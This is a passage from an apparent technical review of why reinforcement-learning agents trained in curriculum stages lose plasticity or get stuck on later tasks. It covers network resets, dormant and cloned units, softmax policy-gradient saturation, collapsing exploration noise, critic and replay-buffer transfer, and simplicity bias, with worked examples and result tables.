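| DrQ | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

The gains varied by task. On one in which a simulated cheetah runs, plain SAC already did well, and resets only caused brief dips. On harder tasks, such as a humanoid running, the agent surpassed its old level after each reset. Emptying the buffer at each reset greatly hurt performance. An agent moving between curriculum stages has a buffer full of experience from the old task, so it may not recover as quickly.

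Even with a full buffer, an agent acts poorly just after a reset. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) avoids this by alternating between two networks, with one acting while the other learns from the shared buffer. At each switch, the acting network is reset and becomes the learner. Averaged over four tasks and two update rates, AltNet's area under the learning curve was about 38 per cent higher than that of SAC and 12 per cent higher than that of ordinary resets.

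Nikishin's team attributed the damage to overfitting to early data, but Klein and colleagues report that the field has since moved towards measurable explanations, such as dead units and weight growth. In one later experiment, agents whose critic rescaled its features to a fixed length did as well after heavy priming as agents that had never been primed. This suggests that heavy priming harms agents mainly by making the critic's estimates explode.

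### Two thousand image tasks and a slippery ant

Nikishin's team studied agents that learn a single task. The best-known evidence on long sequences of tasks comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, Nature, 2024). In one test, a network learned to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, using images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It then moved on to another pair, and so on for thousands of tasks. The tasks didn't get harder, so any decline had to come from the network. It classified up to 88 per cent of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did no better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

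A second test added new image classes five at a time, up to 100, and compared the network at each point with one trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped at first but began to hurt after 40 classes, and by the end the network was 5 per cent less accurate than the one trained from scratch. One would expect this pattern from curriculum overfitting, but the amount of training and the number of tasks rose together, so the test can't separate their effects.

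For reinforcement learning, the team used Slippery Ant. A simulated ant-like robot with eight joints learns to move forwards quickly without wasting effort, and every two million steps the friction of the floor changes, so it must learn to walk again. PPO did well until the first change, then worse and worse after each new one. Specially tuned Adam settings helped, but performance still fell substantially. Agents held up much better with L2 regularisation, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each step, or with the team's own method, continual backpropagation. These results average 100 runs. (A later reanalysis looks at the role of the ant's exploration noise.)

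When the same ant robot trained on a floor with constant friction, PPO improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode. Since the task never changed, long training was enough to cause the collapse. Most of the network's units had gone dormant, its features had lost rank, and its weights had kept growing.

Continual backpropagation keeps a running estimate of how useful each unit is and regularly replaces a small fraction of the least useful ones. Each new unit gets random incoming weights, zero outgoing weights so that it doesn't disturb the output, and cleared Adam averages. A counter protects it from being replaced too soon. On the constant-friction task, the method did better overall than L2 regularisation alone, which kept the weights so small that the ant couldn't commit to a good way of walking. The team still used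 a little L2 regularisation with the method, because without it the results were very sensitive to the settings.

### Why the network doesn't recover

Those experiments showed that networks lose plasticity but did not explain why further training doesn't restore it. If half the units are useless, one would expect the error on a new task to push them back into use.

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, proved that gradient descent alone can't restore a network's lost ability to learn in two situations. In the first, some units are saturated for every input and get no gradient. In the second, some units are clones that do exactly the same thing. The gradient for a weight from unit u to unit v is h(u) × δ(v), where h(u) is the output of u and δ(v) is the error signal arriving at v. Two units with the same incoming and outgoing weights have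 the same h and the same δ, so they receive the same corrections and remain identical. Together they can compute only what a single unit could. The proof also covers groups of units whose individual weights differ, as long as certain sums of weights match.

Changing the optimiser doesn't help much, because the result holds for plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam, provided the optimiser's averages start fresh when the clones form. Weight decay can break the symmetry. To test the theory, Joudaki's team trained a small network, made a wider copy with groups of cloned units, and kept training. The wide network stayed confined to what the small one could do. One step with random noise one-hundredth the size of the gradient was enough to start an escape. Vision transformers, a larger kind of image network, also escaped after a small disturbance but didn't get very far.

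Joudaki's team argue that ordinary learning drives networks towards these traps. A network that has mastered a task tends to compress its features into a few directions, which helps it generalise on that task but produces duplicate units. A trained network is usually only near such a trap, so the proof describes an extreme case. The experiments used image classification and a regression task rather than reinforcement learning.

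In one of those tests, a network learned a drifting target from five million samples, the first half with plain gradient descent and the second half with continual backpropagation. Feature rank fell and error rose during the first half, and both trends reversed in the second. Normalisation layers helped to prevent the damage but couldn't separate clones that had already formed. (Dohare's team, by contrast, found that normalisation made the loss of plasticity worse, so its effect seems to depend on the setting.)

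Lyle and colleagues emphasise the effective learning rate more. They distinguish a network that can no longer reduce its training error from one that can, but generalises badly because of what it learned early on. To address the second problem, they keep the weights at a fixed size, so that the schedule sets the effective rate, and raise the rate again during training. They tested this on addition modulo 117, where a small transformer fits its training examples almost at once but gets unseen sums right only much later, a delay known as grokking. Raising the effective rate could bring on that improvement at any point in training. The method also improved results in image classification and reinforcement learning, where a higher rate helps the network overwrite features it no longer needs. The increase has to be temporary, because a network needs small steps to fine-tune its outputs.

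The replay buffer may also make it harder to learn from new experience. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, analysed a simplified algorithm that fits its value estimates to all past experience after every episode. After k episodes, the newest one makes up only 1/k of the buffer, so its contribution to the gradient is divided by k. The older episodes contribute almost nothing, because the network has just been fitted to them. A second term in the gradient, from changes in the critic's own targets, doesn't shrink in this way, so the 1/k result is exact only where those targets don't depend on later estimates, as at the last step of an episode.

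This could matter for a curriculum that keeps its replay buffer when the task changes. After 10,000 episodes of an easy task, the first episode of the hard one would make up about a ten-thousandth of the data. Wu's team counter the effect by sampling old experience less often, with a weight that falls steadily with age to a minimum. This improved results with three algorithms, including SAC, but they didn't test it on a switch between curriculum stages.

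Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC for a million steps on three simulated robot tasks, with varying amounts of random noise in what the robot sensed and how it moved. Using the probe described above, they found that the critic lost most of its plasticity very early in training, which complicates the idea that damage builds up slowly. Sensor noise sped up the loss on the two harder tasks. On the easiest task, in which a walking robot learns to run, more sensor noise left the critic more plastic on average, perhaps because it kept the agent from settling too early on a simple behaviour.

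In the hardest setting, a four-legged robot running with very noisy sensors, the main problem seemed to be that the critic's estimates exploded. Bordne and Biedenkapp treat this failure as separate from gradual loss of plasticity and more dangerous. Resets every 200,000 steps helped more as sensor noise increased. Each setting had five runs, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

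### Does lost plasticity explain the blocked tasks?

In experiments by Ahn and colleagues, the sweeping robot failed to learn push-wall but then learned window-close. This is hard to explain by lasting, general damage to the network's ability to learn. It is also hard to explain by Joudaki's traps, because silent units and cloned units stay that way whatever the task.

Ahn's team also found that many units were dormant and feature rank was low during the failed pushing task, which suggested lost plasticity. However, the Hessian had a high rank and the weights were still changing a lot, which suggested the opposite. Earlier work had found that weight changes shrink as plasticity declines. A team could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which pair of measures it checked.

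Each of the four published fixes they tried targets one symptom. ReDo resets dormant units. InFeR keeps feature rank high by training the network to fit extra random targets. CReLU gives each unit two outputs, one for positive totals and one for negative, so at least one is almost always nonzero. Wasserstein regularisation keeps the overall spread of the weights close to what it was at the start. With all four, the robot did much worse at the pushing task than an agent with fresh weights.

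Results on the longer task sequences were more mixed. Ahn's team added CReLU or InFeR to ClonEx, a method that protects old skills by keeping the policy close to what it did on earlier tasks. The table shows the average change in success rate compared with learning each task from scratch, with the SAC result first and the PPO result second.

| Method | Easy sequence | Random sequence | Hard sequence |
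|---|---|---|---|
| ClonEx | −0.057 / −0.425 | −0.276 / −0.438 | −0.513 / −0.608 |
| ClonEx with CReLU | −0.196 / −0.325 | −0.213 / −0.275 | −0.558 / −0.610 |
| ClonEx with InFeR | −0.117 / −0.075 | −0.232 / −0.286 | −0.503 / −0.462 |

InFeR removed most of PPO's loss on the Easy sequence and some of it on the others, so low feature rank probably explains part of that loss. InFeR did almost nothing for SAC on the Hard sequence, where SAC's losses were largest.

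Klein and colleagues list resets, layer normalisation, spectral normalisation (which limits how much a layer can amplify its input) and critics trained by classification as the most reliable remedies, and none of these was among the four fixes. They wouldn't necessarily work here. Layer normalisation helps a great deal on a difficult simulated dog task but hurts performance on Meta-World, the robot-arm tasks that Ahn's team used. A complete reset restored learning in their experiments, but it erases the old policy and features along with any damage, so the result doesn't identify which of these had blocked learning.

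A network can lose plasticity and still fail only on some tasks if plasticity depends on the task. In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) define plasticity as the share of the error on a given task that a network removes in k training steps. They built a network that looks healthy by the usual measures but can't learn one task at all.

Their network has one hidden layer and n possible inputs, and its output weights start at zero. Its features respond to n − 2 of the inputs, so for n = 100 its effective rank is 98. The new task asks for a non-zero output only on the other two inputs. The error on those inputs can't change the output weights, because the features there are zero, and it can't change the hidden layer, because the output weights are zero. Training therefore never changes the network, at any learning rate. A wide enough network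 with random hidden weights would, with high probability, remove nearly all the error in one step. The high effective rank is thus misleading about whether the network can learn the new task. The rank of the neural tangent kernel, which captures how a training step on one input affects the output on others, is just as misleading.

Wang's team designed the example to make a point, and real networks are unlikely to get stuck so neatly. Still, it shows that the sweeping robot's network could have been ready to learn to close a window but not to push a puck. It also helps explain why the measures in Ahn's experiment gave conflicting results, since dormancy and rank are computed without reference to the next task. In two standard image and regression tests, measures that used the new task's correct answers better predicted which networks would learn it. But no measure is reliable everywhere, and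 Maheshwari and colleagues note that researchers can construct a counterexample for every proposed correlate of plasticity loss.

The evidence on training length is also uncertain. Dohare's ant got steadily worse over millions of steps, which fits the length test. But Bordne and Biedenkapp found the steepest loss near the start of training. If the same holds for robot arms, cutting a first stage from three million steps to one million might not help much. Their experiment and the constant-friction ant both involve a single task, so neither shows how the length of one stage affects learning in the next.

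A technique known as plasticity injection could test the explanation on the blocked tasks themselves. It freezes the network's existing output layers and adds two identical copies of a fresh set, one trainable and one frozen, with the frozen copy subtracted:

output = old layers + new trainable layers − new frozen layers

At first the two new sets of layers cancel out, so the agent behaves exactly as before but has fresh layers to learn with. Researchers have used this method on critics, and it should also work for actors. If a robot that has mastered sweeping could learn push-wall after the injection, lost plasticity in its output layers had probably blocked it. If it still failed, the likelier causes would be its old features and its old way of acting, which the injection leaves in place.

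## How a trained policy stops finding what the new task rewards

A reinforcement learning agent collects its own training data, whereas a supervised learner is given its data, so what the agent learned on the earlier task helps determine what it sees on the later one.

When the task changes, the old policy still picks the actions, so the first batches of experience contain the old behaviour. The old critic then estimates the value of those actions from what it learned on the old task. Both networks update from that experience and those estimates, and the slightly changed policy collects the next batch. For example, an arm that has learned to sweep a puck into a hole keeps sweeping when the new task is to get the puck past a wall. If it never gets the puck past the wall, no update can favour doing so. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, traced some plateaus in reinforcement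 learning to this coupling between learning and data collection, which can force an agent to learn one thing at a time even when learning several in parallel would be better.

Training a fresh network on a failing agent's data can distinguish this loop from lost plasticity. When Nikishin's team did this, the fresh network learned quickly. If an agent is instead caught in the loop, a fresh network trained on its data should also fail, because the data contains no successes. Running the same test on the arm that failed push-wall would help show which problem it had.

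### Two actions and a swap of rewards

The smallest example of the loop has one state and two actions, A and B. The policy stores a number for each action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the two logits into probabilities. Only the gap between them, z, matters. The probability of A is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose A earns D more reward than B. The expected reward is then a constant plus pD. With a learning rate of a, gradient ascent raises A's logit by aDp(1 − p) per step and lowers B's by the same amount, so

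dz/dt = 2aD p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is 1/4 when the policy is undecided and shrinks towards zero as it becomes sure. It equals 1 / (2 + 2 cosh z), so the equation rearranges to (1 + cosh z) dz = aD dt. An agent that starts undecided, at z = 0, therefore satisfies

z + sinh z = aDT

after T steps. For large z, sinh z is close to e^z / 2, so the chance of picking B falls roughly as 1 / (2aDT). It never reaches zero, but it keeps falling for as long as the training lasts.

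The rewards then swap, so that B earns D more than A. The gap follows the same equation with the sign reversed, so it retraces its path and takes exactly T steps to return to zero, where a fresh agent starts. The table gives the figures for aD = 0.1.

| Steps on the first task | Chance of picking B at the swap | Tries per B | Tries per two Bs in a row | Steps to get back to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
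| 100 | 6.4% | 16 | 246 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.53% | 190 | 36,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 1,990 | 3.9 million | 10,000 |

The agent's choices barely change for most of the recovery time. After 10,000 steps on the first task and 5,000 on the second, it picks B only about once in 990 tries. It picks B 6 per cent of the time after 9,900 steps on the second task, and half the time after 10,000. Over a second task of 10,000 steps, a fresh agent picks B 99.6 per cent of the time on average and the experienced agent 0.4 per cent. Someone who stopped the run after 9,000 steps on the second task would probably call the agent blocked, though it would have recovered with more training.

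The delay is much longer if the new task rewards only two Bs in a row. (This assumes that the agent makes the two choices in different states and that the first task taught it A in both.) A fresh agent chooses B twice once in four tries on average, while an agent trained on the first task for 1,000 steps does so about once in 36,000.

Exact gradient ascent is slow here too, because the gradient for each choice is multiplied by the chance of getting the other one right. The same kind of integral gives a recovery time of about 93,000 steps after a first stage of 1,000, and nearly 10 million after a first stage of 10,000. The recovery time grows roughly as aDT², so making the first stage ten times as long makes recovery take about a hundred times as long. This meets both tests for curriculum overfitting, even though the agent has no network that training could damage.

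The example is simplified. It uses the exact gradient, while real agents estimate it from the actions they try. It has only two actions, no critic and no entropy bonus. It also completely reverses the reward, which a sensible curriculum rarely does, and it has no shared weights through which practice in one state could change the policy in another. Some of the missing features can be added one at a time.

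### More actions, sampling and entropy bonuses

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) studied the same weakness in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, using a repeated game of matching pennies. The learner wins a round by matching its opponent's coin. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 per cent of rounds and tails for the rest. The learner sees the payoff of every action in every round, so it doesn't need to explore.

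Even so, softmax policy gradient adapted poorly. The team measured regret, the gap between the learner's total reward and that of the best single action in hindsight. Regret grew roughly with the square root of the game's length, even with a step size tuned for each length. When the team added a third action that always forfeits the round, regret grew in proportion to the length. Hedge, an older algorithm, kept regret constant regardless of length.

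The useless action, forfeit, slows the learner's switch from heads to tails. While the learner is mastering heads, the logits for tails and forfeit both fall, and the logit for heads rises by as much as the other two fall combined. After the switch, the forfeit logit barely moves. Other things being equal, the gap between heads and tails therefore closes at only two-thirds of the rate at which it opened, so it takes one and a half times as long to close. The gap opens over the first 40 per cent of the game and takes about the remaining 60 per cent to close, so the learner gets back to even odds about when the game ends.

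By the same arithmetic, if there are k actions and the switch moves the reward from one to another, recovery takes roughly k/2 times as long as the original training. With ten actions, it takes about five times as long.

Hennes and colleagues trace the slowness to one factor. The update to an action's logit is

change in logit = learning rate × probability of the action × (its payoff − the average payoff)

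The softmax policy gradient scales the update to each action's logit by the action's current probability, so an action the policy has almost stopped choosing hardly moves, however good it has become. The NeuRD algorithm removes this factor. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that the ordinary update converges to the best action when gradients are exact, but the bound on its progress is proportional to the probability the policy currently gives that action.

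Dropping the factor doesn't remove every delay. With two actions, the gap would grow by aD per step, reach 100 after 1,000 steps and take another 1,000 to return to zero. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) shows this kind of delay in rock-paper-scissors with payoffs that change every 3,000 iterations. Hedge and a related rule slowed markedly after each change because their accumulated values still reflected the old game. A third rule, BNN dynamics, adjusted quickly.

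Sampling adds another problem. An agent that learns only from the actions it takes gets the same update on average as in the exact case, but most of it comes from rare samples. In the two-action example after 1,000 steps, the agent picks B once in 190 tries, and that one try moves the gap by about 0.2, while the other 189 barely move it. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) explains why NeuRD is less steady when it samples. A sampled update divides by the action's probability to correct for how rarely the action comes up. The ordinary update also multiplies by that probability, so the two cancel. NeuRD doesn't, so a rare action can produce an enormous step.

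Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, call a policy that is nearly certain of a poor action "sub-optimally saturated", and they list pre-training on a different task among the causes. The usual sampled update for the chosen action is

change in logit = learning rate × (reward − critic's estimate) × (1 − probability of the action)

When the policy is nearly certain, the last factor in the standard update is nearly zero, so even a very bad reward barely changes the policy. The alternative update omits that factor and changes only the chosen action's logit. If the critic's estimate is correct, the two updates are the same on average. But the alternative still responds to random noise in the reward and to errors in the critic, and either can move the policy away from the action it favors.

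One experiment tested this on a choice between three actions, of which only the third was rewarded. The policy began with a logit of 10 on one of the unrewarded actions, so its chance of picking the rewarded one was about 1 in 22,000. Over 1,000 steps, the policy learned nothing with the usual update or the exact gradient, but learned to pick the rewarded action with the alternative. Without noise in the reward, the alternative failed too.

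Their more realistic test used two standard control problems. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, and in Acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum must swing itself up. Halfway through training, the team swapped the left and right actions. With the step sizes that had worked best before the swap, the usual update never recovered on MountainCar, while the alternative did. The difference on Acrobot was smaller.

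The old critic helped the alternative update to recover. When the task was swapped on MountainCar, the critic probably predicted a return of about −200, but the agent suddenly got much less. Every action looked worse than predicted, so the updates pushed the policy away from whatever it was doing, and its entropy jumped. A critic that underestimates returns has the opposite effect. When Garg and colleagues started the critic's estimate well below any of the true rewards, the alternative did worse than the usual update, even from a policy that didn't yet favor any action. Returns usually fall when a curriculum moves to a harder task, so the old critic will tend to overestimate them, which is the more helpful error.

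An entropy bonus is the standard way to keep a policy from becoming too sure, but adding one did not seem to improve the usual update in these tests. The two-action example suggests a reason. If the bonus has weight τ, the gap follows

dz/dt = 2a p(1 − p)(D − τz)

The bonus pulls the gap back towards zero, but this pull is multiplied by the same vanishing factor p(1 − p) as the reward's, so it can't free a stuck policy quickly. But it can keep the policy from getting so stuck, because the gap stops growing at z = D/τ. With τ equal to a fifth of D, the gap never passes 5, and the agent keeps picking B at least once in 150 tries. After a swap, it returns to even odds within about 450 steps, however long the first stage was. With τ at a hundredth of D, the cap is 100, and the bonus makes no practical difference.

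An entropy bonus helps much in the later stage only if it is strong enough during the earlier one, and with a bonus that strong the agent loses some of the reward on the task it has already mastered.

### Robots that lose their noise

Robots usually choose continuous actions, such as how hard to turn each joint. The PPO policies in these experiments output an average action μ and add random noise with standard deviation s. PPO can adjust s during training and tends to shrink it as the agent improves, because noise makes good actions worse.

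*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) links this shrinking noise to loss of plasticity. The argument starts from the log probability density of an action x, which is −(x − μ)² / 2s² plus terms that don't involve μ, where μ is the policy's average action and s is the standard deviation of its noise. The slope with respect to μ is (x − μ) / s². Actions typically land about s away from μ, so the slope is about 1/s in size, and the curvature is 1/s². PPO's gradients are built from that slope, so when s falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients grow about tenfold and curvature about a hundredfold. The largest stable learning rate for plain gradient descent also falls a hundredfold.

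The team prove that as s falls, the average size of the gradient grows at least as fast as 1/s and the sharpness at least as fast as 1/s², provided that certain averages are finite and certain ratios don't approach zero. They checked the ratios for the gradient result during training, and these neither fell toward zero nor grew very large. They had no efficient way to check the ratios for the sharpness result.

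An experiment tested the predictions by training a simulated seven-jointed arm to reach target positions and resetting the noise to its starting value every 500 training iterations. The noise jumped at each reset while the weights changed gradually, which made the effect of the noise easier to see. The fitted exponents were about 1.24 for the gradient and 2.20 for the sharpness, against predicted minimums of 1 and 2. Noise wasn't the only influence, because at the same noise level the sharpness was about nine times as high in the last cycle as in the first.

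A third result, on the rank of the Hessian, is less informative. As s shrinks, the effective rank falls to at most the number of action dimensions times the batch size. In the arm experiment that limit is 7 × 24,576, or about 172,000, but the actor network has fewer than 7,000 weights, so the rank is below the limit whatever the value of s.

When a policy has almost stopped varying its actions, a softmax agent gets almost no signal because its gradients vanish, while a Gaussian agent gets large, unstable updates from tiny differences between nearly identical actions.

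### The slippery ant again

Grieco and colleagues repeated the slippery ant experiment by Dohare's team with 100 random seeds and recorded the noise. In standard PPO, the noise collapsed along with the reward. L2 regularisation and continual backpropagation prevented the collapse and kept the noise much higher, though both work on the weights. One likely reason for L2 regularisation's effect is that agents often store the logarithm of the noise as a trainable number. If L2 regularisation pulls that number towards zero, it pulls the noise towards 1.

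That is only a correlation, so the team ran two experiments that set the noise by a schedule instead of letting PPO learn it. In the first, the noise shrank as in standard PPO, but the learning rate shrank too, in proportion to s². This prevented the collapse, which supports the argument about sharp curvature. But the ant still adapted badly to new floors. Its reward levelled off slightly above 2,000, while the better methods reached about 4,000.

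In the second experiment, standard PPO without L2 regularisation followed the noise schedule recorded from the L2 runs and did about as well as the L2 agent. The final policies also did equally well when the team tested them without noise. Continual backpropagation scored about 20 per cent lower in that test, whereas Dohare's team had ranked it above L2 when testing with the noise on.

Grieco and colleagues conclude that the standard deviation can fully explain why these treatments work. The evidence is strong for the slippery ant, where changing only the noise schedule reproduced the benefit of L2. But the standard deviation can't explain why Dohare's team also saw a loss of learning ability in image classifiers, which have no exploration noise. The ant experiment also doesn't show whether more noise helps because the ant tries more ways of walking or because the gradients stay manageable.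 The first experiment suggests that both matter, since smaller steps dealt with the instability but left about half the reward missing.

### An arm with a locked joint

The same team then tested adaptation to a new task directly. They trained the simulated arm on its reaching task for 5,000 iterations, locked its base joint so that it had to reach its targets another way, and trained it for 500 more. One group of agents had its noise reset to the starting value of 1.0 when the joint was locked. Three other groups had no reset and used an entropy bonus of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. Each group had 30 seeds.

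The agents with reset noise solved the new task after about 100 iterations, well ahead of the others. The reset changed only the noise and none of the network's weights, so damaged weights were probably not the main thing holding the other agents back. In this case, at least, the network could still learn, but the policy no longer produced experience it could learn from.

The team also ran the policies on a real arm, testing each method on 50 target points. The score combines errors in position and orientation, and a perfect reach earns 0.1.

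| Method | Mean score | Standard deviation across targets |
|---|---|---|
| Noise reset | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| Entropy bonus 0.01 | −0.009 | 0.030 |
| Entropy bonus 0.001 | −0.012 | 0.031 |
| No entropy bonus | −0.013 | 0.031 |

The differences between the reset and the other methods are far too large to be chance variation between targets. But each row covers 50 reaches by a single policy, the one with the median simulated reward after 100 iterations, so the results are weak evidence of how another training run would turn out. Choosing the policies at 100 iterations also favours the fastest method, and the others might have narrowed the gap by iteration 500.

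The entropy bonuses helped only slightly on the real arm. They raise the noise gradually, whereas a reset raises it in one step. A larger bonus might do better, but it would also keep the arm jittery after it learned the task.

The experiment is incomplete evidence for curriculum overfitting because it has no agent that learned the locked-joint task from fresh weights. It shows that resetting the noise speeds up adaptation, but not that the earlier training left the arm worse off than training from scratch would have. The team also used only one length of earlier training.

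### When steady noise isn't enough

Collapsed noise can't fully explain blocked tasks. In the Meta-World experiments by Ahn's team, PPO's noise could not fall below 0.5, yet PPO still lost more than SAC did. An agent can vary its actions a lot and still miss the ones the new task rewards if they are far from the old ones.

Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, work out how much that distance matters. Their agent must end up at a target, and gets a reward that is high only close to it. The agent learns its average movement but explores with a fixed amount of noise. Let d be the distance between the agent's average endpoint and the target, and let w be a width that combines the size of the target with the spread of the noise:

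w² = (target width)² + (noise variance)

When d is well above w, the learning time grows roughly as

e^(d² / 2w²) / d²

Learning takes several hundred times as long if the new target is five widths, rather than three, from where the old policy ends up. If the noise accounts for most of w, raising it enough to turn five widths into three makes learning more than a hundred times as fast in one dimension. This is a good reason to reset the noise when the task changes and to check how far apart the two tasks are. The learning time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but hardly at all with the number of time steps in an episode.

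The model is much simpler than a robot arm. It has no network, and the reward gives the agent almost no guidance until it is close to the target. Meta-World tasks give the agent some reward for partial progress, which should weaken the effect. Vastola and Rajan also found that an agent can escape the effect without extra noise. When the situation varies a lot from episode to episode, the agent's weights grow temporarily and spread its movements more widely. The learning time then grows only polynomially. Varied early tasks might therefore protect an agent better than a single narrow one.

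### What the old critic contributes

In the cases so far, the old policy has caused most of the harm. The best evidence shows that the old critic usually helps, even though its estimates describe a task that no longer exists. In *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) trained SAC on all 100 ordered pairs of ten robot-arm tasks, including each task followed by itself, with a million steps on each task. They then carried over one part of the agent at a time to the second task and reset the rest. The table gives the average forward transfer for each part and the number of pairs on which it clearly helped or clearly harmed.

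| Part carried over | Forward transfer | Pairs helped | Pairs harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, with a new output layer | 0.20 | 54 | 5 |
| Critic, with its old output layer | 0.15 | 41 | 19 |
| Actor, with a new output layer | 0.06 | 30 | 5 |
| Actor, with its old output layer | 0.12 | 37 | 1 |
| Old policy, to collect the first 10,000 steps | 0.09 | 28 | 9 |
| Critic, with only its output layer trainable | −1.29 | 0 | 100 |

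The critic mattered most, but keeping its old output layer raised the number of harmed pairs from 5 to 19. This may be because the last layer holds values specific to the old task, while the layers below hold more general knowledge about where the gripper and the objects are. The actor, by contrast, did better with its old output layer.

For the last row, Wołczyk and colleagues froze all but the final layer of the old critic, and performance fell on all 100 pairs. They suggest that the frozen layers leave the critic with large errors, which harm the actor because it is trained to choose actions the critic rates highly. Softer restrictions also hurt performance. On a ten-task sequence, a mild penalty for drifting from the critic's old outputs cut the average success rate from 0.82 to 0.77, and stronger penalties cut it further.

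The benefits of the separate parts were roughly additive. Carrying over the actor, the critic and the exploring policy together, with new output layers, gave a forward transfer of 0.35, helping 70 pairs and harming one. This is hard to reconcile with the failures that Ahn's team found in similar tasks. The first stage lasted a million steps in this study and three million in Ahn's, which is consistent with long training causing the harm, but the tasks and network designs also differed.

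Old policies could help collect data on a new task, but the choice of policy mattered. The team tested this on a sequence of 20 tasks (the same ten, twice) with elastic weight consolidation, a method that protects old skills by penalising changes to the weights they depend on. The agent normally began each task with 10,000 random steps, and its average forward transfer was −0.14. Using the previous task's policy for those steps made no difference. Picking at random among all the earlier policies raised transfer to 0.21, and trying each one and keeping the best raised it to 0.28. An ordinary curriculum would most likely use the previous stage's policy to collect data, which was the least useful of the three choices.

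### What the replay buffer contributes

An agent that moves to a new task can keep its stored experience or discard it, and both choices have drawbacks. Wołczyk and colleagues kept all of it and trained SAC on old and new experience together, which reduced transfer across the 100 pairs. On the 20-task sequence, this agent's average success rate was 9 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for an agent that kept only a small sample of old experience and used it to copy its earlier policies. Old experience can be useful as a record of what to do, but it's a poor basis for estimating the new task's rewards.

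Discarding the buffer also has a drawback, which is clearest when the agent trains on the same task again. Repeating a task should produce strong positive transfer, but it brought no special benefit in the Meta-World runs of *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*. The empty buffer and the new output layer may not be the only reasons, because the agent also began the second round with a new critic.

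A new critic may do more damage than expected, because its estimates start out random and the actor immediately begins to follow them. An actor that was already good can therefore get worse before the critic's estimates are accurate enough to reinforce what it was doing right. This would also fit the results of Wołczyk's team, who found that the critic was the most valuable part to keep. The two sets of experiments used different versions of the tasks and different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

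The same work also reports forward transfer scores for PPO, which has no replay buffer, on different modes of two Atari games. Training on the same mode twice always gave clearly positive transfer, though often well below 1, perhaps because each switch still replaced the last layer of both networks. Agents that kept training through the whole sequence averaged a forward transfer of 0.73 on Space Invaders and 0.64 on Freeway, compared with −0.21 on the Meta-World tasks.

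Transfer is easier in these games than in the robot tasks, because each mode is a variation on a single game and the old behaviour is nearly right. Even so, practice on the harder modes did not always help. Training on Space Invaders modes with fast-falling bombs transferred poorly to some of the slower modes. In Freeway, earlier practice improved performance on the default mode, which has the lightest traffic, only if it was on that mode or one other. Each score in the grids averages only three runs, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single score.

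## How early training discards features the later task needs

An agent can fail a later task because its network barely responds to the part of the input that now matters, even if the network can still learn and the policy still explores. For example, if a robot has only pushed pucks across an empty table, nothing in its training depended on walls, so its network's response to a wall may have shrunk to almost nothing by the time a task puts one in the way.

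### Strong signals first

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, even when the simple rule fits the data badly. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of curricula on this simplicity bias. A network that starts from small weights first learns the directions in the data that explain most of the variation, and its hidden layer settles into a compressed form that represents little else. The other directions then produce almost no activation and so almost no gradient, which makes them hard to recover later.

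Two weights are enough to show how this works. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the correct output is s times the input. The number s measures how strongly the input predicts the answer. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other, so if the weights start out equal, their product u = ab follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The factor u makes a weak response slow to grow. If both weights start at 0.01, the response to an input with s = 1 reaches half its final strength after 4.6 units of time (steps multiplied by the learning rate). The response to an input with s = 0.25, with its own pair of weights, takes 15.6 units to reach half its final strength.

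If an early task makes the input useless (s = 0), the response shrinks from its starting value u₀ to u₀ / (1 + 2u₀t) after time t. The table shows a network whose two weights both start at 0.5. It trains on this early task, then on a later task that needs the input in full (s = 1).

| Time on the early task | Response left | Time to half-learn the input afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
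| 10 | 0.042 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.0049 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 3.8 |

A longer early stage does more harm, but each tenfold increase adds only about one unit of delay. The effect was much worse for the two-action policy that had stopped exploring, which took as long to recover as it had spent training. Weight decay shrinks the unused weights exponentially, so it makes the delay grow in proportion to the length of the early stage. This is awkward because L2 regularisation has much the same effect and was one of the better treatments for the slippery ant.

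A fresh baseline network with weights of 0.01 needs 4.6 time units to half-learn the input, which is longer than any time in the table. So the example shows negative transfer only if the baseline starts with larger weights.

### A rule with two exceptions

Rubruck's team tested their theory by giving people and networks the same task. Learners sorted eight cartoon bugs, which differed in wing shape, body pattern and antennae, into good and bad. One feature gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the two exceptions. If all eight bugs come up equally often, neither of the other two features predicts the answer by itself. They help only in combination, so a learner with a simplicity bias has little reason to keep them.

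The team randomly assigned 207 people to three orders of training. Everyone did five blocks of 48 trials, were shown the right answer after each trial, and saw each bug equally often overall. With no curriculum, a quarter of the trials in every block were exceptions. In the simple-to-complex order, the share of exceptions rose in equal steps from zero to a half, and in the complex-to-simple order it fell in the same steps from a half to zero. Each person then classified every bug twice without feedback.

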